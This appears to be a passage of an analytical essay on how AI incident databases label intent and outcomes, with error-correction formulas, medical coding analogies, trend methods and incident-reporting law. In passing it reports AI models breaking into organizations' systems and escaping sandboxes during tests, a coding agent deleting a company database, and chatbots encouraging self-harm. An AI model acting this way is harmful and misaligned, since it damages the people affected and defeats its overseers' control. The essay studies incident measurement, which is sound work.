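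The narrower range doesn't make the MIT labels more accurate. They mark intent as unclear in barely 1% of cases, and news reports probably leave it unclear more often than that. The AI Incident Database defines the MIT field by how a source presents the risk, so a labeler can give a firm answer whenever the journalist sounded sure. MIT's own tracker, which also labels the database's incidents automatically, tags about half of them as intentional. That is roughly eight points above the other figure, although the bounds are only one point apart. Newer incidents may explain some of the difference.

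The jump from 4% to 42% reflects changes in coders and rules as well as in incidents, so it doesn't measure how much more malicious AI incidents have become. The Georgetown annotators classified a much smaller set of incidents, and they chose "deliberate or expected" if the system had acted roughly as someone responsible for it expected.

Hoffmann's random sample of 200 incidents contains a different kind of uncertainty. In 48 of them, she could not tell misuse from harm by design, because outsiders couldn't see whether the user had abused an ordinary model or used one built to do harm. The user intended harm in either case, so only the developer's intent is uncertain. An analyst who counted the 48 as "unknown intent" would create a 24-point range in the share of incidents where someone intended harm, even though Hoffmann had already established that someone did in all 48.

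Because of this uncertainty, there could be as many as 48 more misuse incidents than the confirmed cases. Misuse and harm by design call for different remedies, so the right remedy is unknown for nearly a quarter of the sample.

For other incidents in the sample, Hoffmann had to decide whether anyone meant harm. Some could have been either harm by design or integration harm, and only someone who knew how the company made its decisions could tell which. She presumed that such edge cases were unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary, which lowers the intentional share. This presumption can't explain the 89 incidents of AI failure, the largest group, but it could count a rigged algorithm as unintentional if the company left no evidence of rigging it.

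A database can avoid the default by recording how sure its coders are. The "known" and "potential" labels in Pittaras and McGregor's taxonomy of failures would work equally well for intent. Counting only the known cases would give a low figure, and adding the potential ones would raise it.

### When the label is wrong

Bounds allow for missing labels but not for mistaken ones. To correct for mistakes, an analyst needs four quantities:

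- *p* is the true share of recorded incidents that were intentional.
- *s*, the sensitivity, is the share of intentional incidents that coders label intentional.
- *c*, the specificity, is the share of unintentional incidents that coders label unintentional.
- *q* is the share of all incidents that coders label intentional, which is the figure that readers see.

The formula that connects them is

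q = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

The reported number of intentional incidents includes those that coders identify correctly and the accidents they mistake for attacks. Suppose 400 of 1,000 incidents are intentional, and coders recognize 70% of those and label 95% of the accidents correctly. They would identify 280 intentional incidents and mislabel 30 of the 600 accidents as intentional. Their reported total would be 310, or 31% of incidents, which is nine percentage points too low even though 85% of their labels are correct.

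Anyone who knows *s* and *c* can rearrange the formula to recover the true share:

p = (q − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, this is (0.31 − 0.05) / 0.65, or 0.40. The correction works only if *s* and *c* add up to more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, coders are as likely to write "intentional" for an accident as for an attack, so their labels give no information about intent and the formula divides by zero.

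An accurate correction also requires good estimates of the error rates. If the analyst assumed that coders caught 80% of intentional incidents, the corrected share would be 35%, but if the analyst assumed 60%, it would be 47%. The only way to get reliable estimates is to establish intent from better evidence for a sample of incidents and check how often the coders were right.

Mistakes can also make the intentional share too high. With the same error rates, if only 5% of 1,000 incidents were intentional, coders would catch 35 of the 50 attacks but mislabel about 48 of the 950 accidents as attacks, so they would report a share of about 8%. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when about 14% of incidents are intentional, so the reported share is too high below that level and too low above it.

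Classifying incidents of unknown intent as accidents by default lowers sensitivity (*s*), because each intentional incident whose motive the coder can't establish becomes a miss. A database that does this and has many unknowns will have low sensitivity however careful its coders are.

### Errors that are not random

The formula uses one value of *s* for all attackers, but some attackers are much easier to recognize than others. Suppose that clumsy criminals cause half of the 400 intentional incidents and skilled ones cause the other half. Coders recognize the clumsy criminals 90% of the time and the skilled ones 50% of the time, so the average is still 70%. But the record will contain 180 clumsy attacks and 100 skilled ones, and a reader would conclude that clumsy criminals are responsible for almost two-thirds of attacks.

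Skilled attackers can hide by using stolen keys, VPNs and ordinary-looking requests. Once a company catches an actor, however, its investigators can attach a name and a motive to everything that actor did. The intent field will therefore be nearly complete for actors who were caught, but for those who did the same things unnoticed, it will be blank or, under a default rule, marked "accident".

The counts also depend on which incidents get recorded. Hoffmann described a bias toward attention-grabbing stories, and Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that databases built on news also favor events reported in English and underrepresent chronic and diffuse harms. A fraud with a clear perpetrator and victim is more newsworthy than a benefits algorithm that has been slightly wrong for years. Companies do little to fill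 the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Those incidents were all already in public databases, so an accident that only the company knows about will presumably go unrecorded.

Such selection can have a large effect. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur and 200 are intentional. If 30% of the intentional incidents and 10% of the accidents reach a database, it will hold 60 intentional incidents and 80 accidents. Intentional incidents would then make up 43% of the database but only 20% of all incidents. The misclassification formula can't fix this, because every label in the database could be correct. Only information from outside the database, such as a survey of victims or a complete set of company logs, would show how many accidents are missing.

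Selection and mislabeling can also bias the share in opposite directions. If coders with the error rates from the earlier example labeled those 140 incidents, they would report a share of about 33%. That is closer to the truth than 43%, but only because the two errors happen to offset each other. More accurate coding would therefore make the published figure less accurate.

### Gunshot wounds and overdoses

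Hospitals and coroners have recorded intent for much longer than AI databases have, so their records offer a test of these arguments. US hospital coders follow CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), the national rules for turning medical records into standard codes. Under the version in force since October 2026, a coder who doesn't know the intent behind an injury records it as accidental. The coder may use "undetermined" only if the record specifies that nobody can determine the intent. So if a doctor writes only "gunshot wound to the leg", the coder records the injury as an accident.

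In *Assessment of the Accuracy of Firearm Injury Intent Coding* (2022), Miller, Azrael and colleagues measured errors in hospitals' codes for the intent behind gunshot injuries. They read the medical records of 1,227 people who came to three US trauma centers with gunshot wounds, judged the intent in each case using a detailed manual, and compared their judgments with the hospitals' codes.

| | Hospital code: assault | Hospital code: anything else | Total |
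|---|---|---|---|
| Assault, on review | 555 | 282 | 837 |
| Not assault, on review | 26 | 364 | 390 |
| Total | 581 | 646 | 1,227 |

Assaults made up 68% of the cases on review but only 47% according to the hospital codes. Of the 837 assaults, 555 were coded as assaults, a sensitivity of 0.66. Of the 390 other cases, 364 were not, a specificity of 0.93. Putting these values and the true share of 68% into the formula must give 47%, because all the numbers come from the same table.

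The hospitals had coded most of the missing assaults as accidents. They coded 432 injuries as unintentional, and on review only 148 of them were. Someone using these codes to plan a campaign on safe gun storage would have thought accidents were more than twice as common as they were.

The default rule explains only part of this. In about half of the assaults, the notes explicitly described violence, such as a robbery or a drive-by shooting, and coders still classified 22% of those as accidents. They did the same for 35% of the assaults with only circumstantial evidence. Hospital coders read charts mainly for billing. Trauma registrars, whose job includes recording how an injury happened, identified 96% of the assaults, so much of the "unknown" intent was in the records. Automated labelers and hurried editors who work from a few articles may likewise miss recorded evidence of intent in AI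 incidents.

*EMS injury cause codes more accurate than emergency department visit ICD-10-CM codes* (Snyder, Ising and Waller, 2024) reports much larger errors in North Carolina. It compares intent determined from ambulance crews' records with the emergency department codes for 3,401 of the same visits. The codes identified only 18% of the assaults, partly because a quarter of the visits had no firearm code.

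The two studies together show why analysts should measure coding error rates separately for each data source. Emergency departments in North Carolina coded 13.6% of these visits as assaults. Snyder and colleagues' error rates imply that the true share was about 57%. But an analyst who corrected the 13.6% with the sensitivity and specificity from Miller's three hospitals would get 12%, which is further from 57% than the raw figure. Analysts of an AI incident database would have the same problem if they measured coders' accuracy on English-language news and applied the result to company reports.

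There has been a dispute over whether assault or undetermined would be the better default for firearm injuries. AHIMA, an association of people who manage medical records, supported assault because it thought a default code should represent the most common condition. Snyder and colleagues objected that the most common condition varies from place to place. Assaults were 68% of the cases in Miller's urban trauma centers but 51% of the ambulance records across North Carolina, so a default to assault could replace one exaggeration with another. They also worried that it would add to the stigma on communities that already suffer most from gun violence. They saw difficulties with "undetermined" too, because it makes injuries harder to track by intent.

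For AI incidents, "unknown" seems clearly the best default. It makes the total less tidy, but readers can still calculate bounds from it. Once a coder has merged presumed accidents with real ones, nobody can separate them. US hospitals used "undetermined" as the default until October 2015. Miller and colleagues found that coders at one hospital group identified 77% of assaults before that date and 66% at the three hospitals afterwards. The change of default may have contributed to the decline, but the later figure also includes a hospital that the earlier one does not.

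Bounds can fail when cases with a recorded intent are misclassified, as drug deaths illustrate. According to *Discerning suicide in drug intoxication deaths*, US authorities classified 84% of fatal drug intoxications among people aged 15 and over in 2015 as accidents, 10% as suicides and 6% as undetermined. Counting none or all of the undetermined deaths as suicides puts the share of suicides between 10% and 16%. The upper bound holds only if the deaths classified as accidents were accidents. Recorded accidents so outnumber recorded suicides that even a low error rate among them would greatly change the suicide share. If one in ten was a suicide, the share would be at least 18%.

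An overdose often leaves little evidence of what the person wanted, and *Suicide and unintentional poisoning mortality trends in the United States, 1987-2006* notes that suicide is not a default ruling. Officials who investigate deaths need positive evidence for it, so doubtful cases end up in other categories. *Variable Classification of Drug-Intoxication Suicides across US States* warns that differences in how states investigate deaths could also distort comparisons between them. Different standards for inferring malice would similarly distort comparisons between two AI companies.

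More background data may not help much. *Suicide or undetermined intent?* used Sweden's national registers, which link each death to facts such as the person's education, psychiatric care and earlier self-harm. People whose deaths were officially classified as suicides differed in these respects from people whose deaths were classified as undetermined, but the study could not establish what share of the undetermined deaths were suicides. Few AI incident records contain this much information about the person responsible, so their editors have even less basis for dividing the unknown cases among intent categories.

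### Errors in outcome labels

Classifying incidents by behavior or harm doesn't require knowing the motive, but those labels also have gaps and mistakes. The Georgetown annotators marked the severity of harm as unclear in 16 incidents, besides the 44 in which they couldn't tell whether there had been harm or a near miss.

A small trial in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) suggests the same. Two experts independently classified ten incidents from the same press reports, and their agreement on the severity of harm scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers then compared eight AI models' answers with those the experts had agreed on, and the models did best on the causal labels, which include intent. But those labels also include timing, and nearly every incident in the database happened after deployment, so a model could score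 well on timing by always giving the same answer. As with Cisco's raters, agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, since the press report may be wrong about the motive.

Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, provide the best measurements of errors in technical labels. They collected 6,639 incidents, mostly from public catalogs of software vulnerabilities, and had three language models sort them into 20 types of security risk. They then checked the labels by hand to measure each category's precision, the share of its incidents that belong there. Precision was 93% for prompt injection but 13% for weaknesses in "vectors and embeddings", the numerical form in which AI systems store text for searching.

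The least accurate categories were mostly ones that closely resemble another category. Precision was 31% for incidents in which a system revealed its hidden instructions. This is because attackers often extract those instructions to write a better prompt injection, so a single event can fit both categories. Lambros and Wilson corrected their counts with a more complex version of the formula above, which also includes the uncertainty about the error rates in the result. After the correction, the possible ranks of some categories spanned ten or more of the 20 places.

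Careful rules can make harm labels much more consistent. In Allmendinger and colleagues' study, two AI coders using a written codebook had agreement scores of 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk and 0.76 to 0.83 on who had suffered the harm. Both coders were Claude models and might make the same mistakes, although the main one agreed closely with a human on 100 incidents. The risk types include misuse, so the scores for risk type don't measure agreement on outcome labels alone.

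Outcome labels are therefore not reliably more accurate than intent labels, but their errors are usually easier to find. Lambros and Wilson could have a person read 1,200 incident descriptions and decide which category each belonged in. Rereading helps less with intent, because the record may contain a lie. Snyder and colleagues counted a patient who reported a drive-by shooting as an assault victim, but they concede that he may have shot himself by accident. Chat logs pose the same difficulty when a user gives a false reason for a request.

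Outcome-based counts don't avoid selection bias either. If an AI agent copies a company's customer records and nobody notices, the break-in will be missing from a count of harmful behavior as well as from a count of attacks.

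## Which scheme shows trends

A trend compares two periods, so an error that is the same in both may not matter much, while an error that changes can create a trend by itself. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw counts like these mix at least three things: how readily people report incidents, how much people use AI, and how often that use causes harm. As a formula,

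N = r × E × h

Here *N* is the number of recorded incidents, and *r* is the share of harmful events that get recorded. *E* is exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm, such as the number of conversations or miles driven. *h* is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure.

Suppose a database has 20 incidents involving a chatbot one year and 40 the next. Any of these changes could explain the increase:

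| Year and explanation | Share recorded | Conversations | Harmful events per 10,000 conversations | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2% | 10 million | 1 | 20 |
| Second year: more reporting | 4% | 10 million | 1 | 40 |
| Second year: more use | 2% | 20 million | 1 | 40 |
| Second year: a more harmful chatbot | 2% | 10 million | 2 | 40 |
| Second year: much more use of a safer chatbot | 2% | 40 million | 0.5 | 40 |

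Dividing the second year's count by the first year's gives

N₂/N₁ = (r₂/r₁) × (E₂/E₁) × (h₂/h₁)

If the database records 2% of harmful events in both years, *r₂/r₁* equals 1, so an analyst can measure the change in harmful events without knowing that 98% of them are missing. If the recorded share rises from 2% to 3% and the number of harmful events stays the same, the count still rises by half.

The share of incidents recorded can change for mundane reasons. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and its editor Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* that clusters among them partly reflect what he researched. He had noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election and worked backward through local coverage. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 new entries on political influence concern Kosovo. Some of the 148 describe much older events,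 such as a wrongful arrest in 2021. Counting by event date keeps that arrest out of the 2026 total, but it undercounts recent years until editors catch up.

Constant errors in intent labels can still distort a trend. The coders in the earlier example, who recognized 70% of intentional incidents and mislabeled 5% of accidents, reported a true share of 40% as 31%. If the true share rose to 50%, they would report 37.5%, which understates the increase but gets its direction right.

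Now suppose the true share stays at 40% while the coders improve and recognize 90% of intentional incidents. The reported share rises from 31% to 39% (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6). An analyst who assumed detection was unchanged would calculate that the true share had risen to 52%. The new figure is more accurate than the old one, but comparing them is misleading unless someone relabels the first year's incidents by the new method.

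### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a framework called SORT for separating these causes. An analyst begins with a "monitoring question" that specifies a subject (who or what is at risk), an opportunity (what exposes them to harm), a risk event (the harm to count) and a timeframe. For example, how many incidents involving injury or property damage do autonomous vehicles have per year, per million miles driven on US public roads?

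The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than two orders of magnitude, the analyst gives no estimate. Incident databases mainly supply a lower bound on harm.

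Comparing the two trends gives one of four trajectories:

| Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Trajectory | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Escalating | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Rising | Falling | Mitigating | Keep monitoring, since safeguards seem to be working |
| Falling | Rising | Concentrating | Protect the people who are still exposed |
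| Falling | Falling | Receding | Continue with existing measures |

If the analyst can't establish either trend, the question is "unclassifiable". Total harm can grow even on a "mitigating" trajectory, because exposure may rise faster than the rate of harm falls.

Autonomous vehicles are a fairly clear example because US regulators require companies to report certain crashes. The number of matching incidents nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so incidents per million miles fell by about 42%, from about 9.4 to 5.4. Neither the crash count nor the mileage depends on anyone's intent, though the mileage is less certain because it was extrapolated from industry figures.

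### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case study covers US users who seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues ask in how many of these conversations the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and compare 2024 with 2025.

Incident databases were little help. A language model found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But its estimate of the harmful conversations they covered rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, mostly because two of the 2025 entries described widespread problems instead of single cases. The OECD's monitor had eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After removing duplicates and general stories, Mengesha and colleagues were left with one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

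They therefore built an estimate from other sources. They used ChatGPT's user numbers and market share to calculate that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then used OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which found that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. From OpenAI's tests of successive models, they estimated that 60% of replies in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

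| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesirable reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share of conversations with such a reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The trajectory is "mitigating", with medium confidence. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They drew many random values within roughly those limits and adjusted the results for doubt about each trend's direction. This gave "mitigating" a weight of 59%, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%.

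The conclusion depends on less evidence than the number of sources suggests. The study calculates harm as the number of conversations multiplied by the share of undesirable replies, so dividing harm by exposure leaves only that share. The improvement from 60% to 33% therefore comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, which Mengesha and colleagues apply to every other company's chatbots. OpenAI also ran those tests on "challenging" conversations, so 60% is probably too high for typical ones. A constant exaggeration wouldn't affect the trend, but if the newer models had improved mainly on hard cases, the real improvement would be smaller. The study also measures model behavior rather than injuries, and a user may come to no harm after a bad reply.

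Mengesha and colleagues also checked whether their language model could find relevant incidents as well as people could. On whether a chatbot incident fully matched the question, agreement among four human raters averaged 0.68, and agreement between the model and the humans averaged 0.81. The humans agreed more about whether the risk event had occurred (0.87) than about whether the incident involved the right subject (0.51). The sample was very small, and one perfect match between the model and a human made the researchers suspect that the rater had seen the model's labels. These scores apply only to the database search and don't validate the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million.

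SORT works less well for intentional harm. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. In Verizon's data, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects changes in who contributed data. Nobody knows the total number of attacks, because attackers don't disclose them and failed attacks often go unreported.

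Deepfake investment scams also could not be classified. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but its annual report had no section on AI until the 2025 edition. By one estimate, under 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

Missing data on exposure is another obstacle besides intent. Wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition don't require intent, but they were also unclassifiable, partly because nobody systematically tracks how often state and local police run searches. An outcome-based scheme can produce a rate only if someone has measured exposure, which in this case is the number of searches.

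### Intentional incidents in the MIT tracker

On its tracker of the AI Incident Database, MIT reports that the share of incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share attributed to humans. The proportion involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also grew, while the proportion due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

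One category's share can fall just because another category has grown. If accidents stay at 100 a year while attacks rise from 50 to 100, the accident share falls from 67% to 50%, even though AI has become no more reliable. The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* has the same limitation because it tracks how media coverage shifts among 14 themes. A theme's share may decline while its number of incidents grows.

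The MIT figures avoid one problem because the same automated pipeline labels every year's incidents, but the news reports it processes may have changed. A story about a deepfake scam usually makes the criminal purpose obvious, so as these scams spread, criminal intent could become easier to detect on average as well as more common. The rise is plausible and consistent with the growth in fraud, but its size is uncertain.

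In MIT's June 2026 trial, all eight models matched the final causal labels more often than the two experts had first matched each other. But MIT chose the ten incidents to cover different kinds of risk, not different years. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the labels were as accurate for 2021 as for 2025, as they would need to be to show a trend reliably.

Researchers also revised the instructions for one set of labels, the EU AI Act's risk levels, and tested the revisions on the same ten incidents. The improvement may not carry over to other incidents, so MIT plans to keep some human-reviewed incidents for later checks. Consistency also varied by model. When each model labeled the same incidents three times, Claude Opus 4.6 was 94% consistent on average, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

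MIT intends to relabel the entire database with an updated model and instructions. This will change past figures, but using the new method only for new incidents would be worse, because the switch could look like a real jump. The OECD's monitor has this problem for now, because it switched from older machine learning techniques to language models in November 2024 and the OECD is still relabeling earlier entries.

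### One disclosure, several entries

Counts can also rise when a database lists the same event twice. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during security tests. The OECD's monitor has an entry from that day, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests*, and another from September 1, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*.

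| | July 30 entry | September 1 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Three organizations | Three organizations |
| Harm types | Human or fundamental rights; reputational | Economic/property; reputational |
| AI system task | Other | Event/anomaly detection |

Both entries describe the same break-ins. The September entry followed Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an August 31 post about what the company had changed since the July disclosure. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training and testing, which is a response to harm rather than a new incident. The duplicate affects the category counts as well as the total, because a count by harm type would include the break-ins once as a rights violation and once as economic harm.

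A third entry, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), dated August 10, combines test escapes by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot. It probably includes some of the same break-ins.

To avoid duplicates, the monitor uses software to find the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to each new event's, and a language model decides whether any of them belong together. This evidently failed for the two Anthropic entries. Such failures can also occur without a long gap between articles. Two entries from April 19, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Mitos AI Withheld Over Cybersecurity Risks and Unauthorized Access* and *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Surround Anthropic's Mythos AI*, apparently describe the same unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model (misspelled "Mitos" in the first title).

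Duplicates distort a trend when their share changes, and stories that journalists keep returning to are likely to produce more of them. In the self-harm case study, matches in the OECD monitor rose almost tenfold with duplicates and general stories included, and threefold after Mengesha and colleagues removed them.

Removing duplicates requires a rule about what counts as one incident. Anthropic counted three incidents in six test runs, four of which affected the same organization. These could therefore count as one disclosure, three incidents or six runs. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a database should count a recurring failure once or every time as one of the field's open problems. Editors could use any of these rules to track trends if they applied it consistently.

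Better detection also changed the total. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's search of 141,000 test transcripts had missed a fourth case, from January 2026. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. The known total rose from three to four in September, eight months after the fourth case occurred.

### More attackers or weaker safeguards

Outcome labels are the better basis for rates, because analysts can often match them to a measure of exposure, such as crashes to miles or bad replies to conversations. But a rate of harmful outcomes doesn't explain why it changed. Suppose a provider handles a million conversations each year, and the number of harmful outputs that users obtain on purpose doubles:

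| | First year | Second year, if attackers increased | Second year, if safeguards weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious attempts | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that succeed | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Harmful outputs | 100 | 200 | 200 |

An outcome-based record would show the same increase in both cases, although they call for different remedies.

Intent labels can distinguish between the two explanations, but only if they also cover failed attempts. In either case, a public database of intentional incidents would contain at most the 200 successes. Calculating the success rate also requires counting the requests that the model refused, which Cisco's separate labels for intent and content make possible. In practice, only the provider can count them. It would also need to apply the same definition of malicious intent each year, or relabel a sample of old conversations whenever the definition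 changed.

Labels for model behavior become outdated as AI changes. A category for "wrote malicious code" made sense when a chatbot gave the code to a person, but it doesn't show whether an agent ran the code. Adding a new category records the difference but breaks the comparison with earlier years. Sidhu and colleagues also describe this dilemma. Editors can reduce the problem by labeling one year's incidents under both the old and new categories to see how much of a change in the counts comes from the new definitions.

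Mylius (2025) argues in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that automated labeling makes it practical to apply new categories to old records. However, relabeling cannot recover details that the original reports left out. Categories of harm, such as death or financial loss, change more slowly than categories of behavior, so they are safer for comparisons over many years.

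## What triggers a legal duty to report

If the law made every company report the same kinds of incident, the share of incidents on record would depend less on what journalists notice. But as of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California now requires it too, and New York and Illinois will in 2027.

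Nearly all the duties below depend on harm or on what the model did. A user's intent almost never decides whether a company must report, though it can affect what the report contains.

| Duty | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Role of intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national regulators | Harm that an incident or malfunction caused | 2, 10 or 15 days | Indirect, through misuse the provider could have foreseen |
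| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | The same | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | None |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Harm, or a model's deception of its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | On the model's side |
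| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of the most advanced models | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | On the model's side |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Operators of important services, to national cybersecurity authorities | Actual or possible disruption | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month | The first warning must mention suspected malice |

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

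Under the AI Act, a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system counts as a "serious incident" if it causes, even indirectly, one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU legal obligations that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

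These resemble the OECD's four kinds of harm but have higher thresholds. Sidhu and colleagues note that the definition, like the OECD's, leaves out near misses.

Article 73 applies this definition to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. The provider must report to the regulator in the country where the incident occurred, no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or for a serious incident that harms people's collective interests across several EU countries. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause, which protects evidence of the system's behavior.

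The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, explains how to apply these terms. An incident causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The link can be indirect, as when software misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. Losing patient records counts as an irreversible disruption only if nobody can reliably restore them, and an infringement of fundamental rights counts only if it is significant and on a large scale. A hiring system that excludes applicants by ethnicity would qualify, but a single unfair rejection probably would not.

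None of this depends on whether anyone meant harm, but an "incident or malfunctioning" must have caused the harm. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and its examples are misclassifications, drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behavior. Deliberate abuse of a system that works as designed fits this description poorly, just as the energy firm fraud had no obvious place in a taxonomy of failures.

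### Misuse that the provider could have foreseen

The draft deals with abuse mainly through "reasonably foreseeable misuse", EU law's term for use outside the intended purpose that a provider could have expected. It limits the causal link to cases where people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a foreseeable way, and excludes harm that results from "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users".

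This test concerns what the provider could have predicted, not what the user wanted. Both malicious and innocent conduct can fall on either side of the line, as these invented examples about a hiring tool show:

| | The provider could have expected it | The provider could not have expected it |
|---|---|---|
| The user meant no harm | A busy recruiter rejects everyone with a low score without reading their applications | A clerk uploads another company's personnel files, and the tool ranks the wrong people |
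| The user meant harm | A recruiter sets the tool's filters to exclude older applicants | A recruiter with a grudge secretly rewrites rivals' applications so that the tool ranks them last |

If the harm was serious enough, the provider would have to report the cases in the middle column but not those on the right. An incident database that used "reportable" as a sign of intent, or of innocence, would misclassify half of them.

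What a provider can foresee also changes. Once a case of a recruiter rewriting applications becomes public, the provider can hardly call the next such case unexpected. The same conduct might therefore go unreported one year and require a report the next, and incidents would appear to have risen.

The exclusion also conflicts with one of the draft's aims. The Commission wants reports to give early warning of harmful patterns, but providers are least likely to have foreseen new kinds of misuse. Providers are also the first to judge whether they could have foreseen the misuse, so a provider that would rather not file has a reason to call it unexpected. A better rule for early warning would require a report whenever the harm was serious and let the provider argue in the report that nobody could have predicted the cause.

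The Commission could still change this, since it does not appear to have adopted a final version of the guidance by early December 2026. According to *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025), the public had until November 7, 2025 to comment, and Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026.

The starting date for the Article 73 reporting duty is also in doubt, because the EU has postponed other duties for high-risk systems. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, says that certain deployers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights under Article 27 from December 2, 2027. Article 73 also covers high-risk systems, so regulators may see few reports under it before then, although a new date for Article 27 doesn't by itself change the date for Article 73.

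### The duty for the most capable models

A separate duty already applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Under Article 55, their providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

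However, the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for the models inside them. For example, the coding tool Cursor was running on Claude Opus 4.6 when it deleted PocketOS's database. Cursor is a system, and Claude Opus 4.6 is a model. To fill the gap, the Commission relies on its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models and on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies don't have to sign the Code, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance.

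The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the Code's deadlines:

| Deadline | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself |
| 10 days | Death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights |

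Four of the five kinds of harm in these rows appear in some form in the Act's definition, but cybersecurity breaches do not. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the Commission's guidelines also count such breaches as serious incidents but are not binding. A provider that signed the Code may therefore have promised to report a breach that the Act arguably doesn't cover.

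Nothing in this list depends on who was using the model. In the hypothetical break-in, the provider would have the same duty to report a serious breach whether the user was the criminal, the student or the office worker. The provider would have no duty to report the authorized tester's break-in, because the company had agreed to it.

The report would still help a regulator tell the three apart. It must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, with the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any way someone got around the safeguards. The criminal's inputs would include the false claim that the company had hired him, and the office worker's would include an ordinary request for a summary. The report would contain much of the evidence about motive, although the Code has no field for it.

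The Code also covers events that caused no harm. Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that near misses appear three times in the Code but nowhere in the AI Act. If near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, for example, the provider must reassess its whole safety framework. It must also track near misses for its own purposes, but it has to report a pattern of them only if the pattern seems connected to a serious incident.

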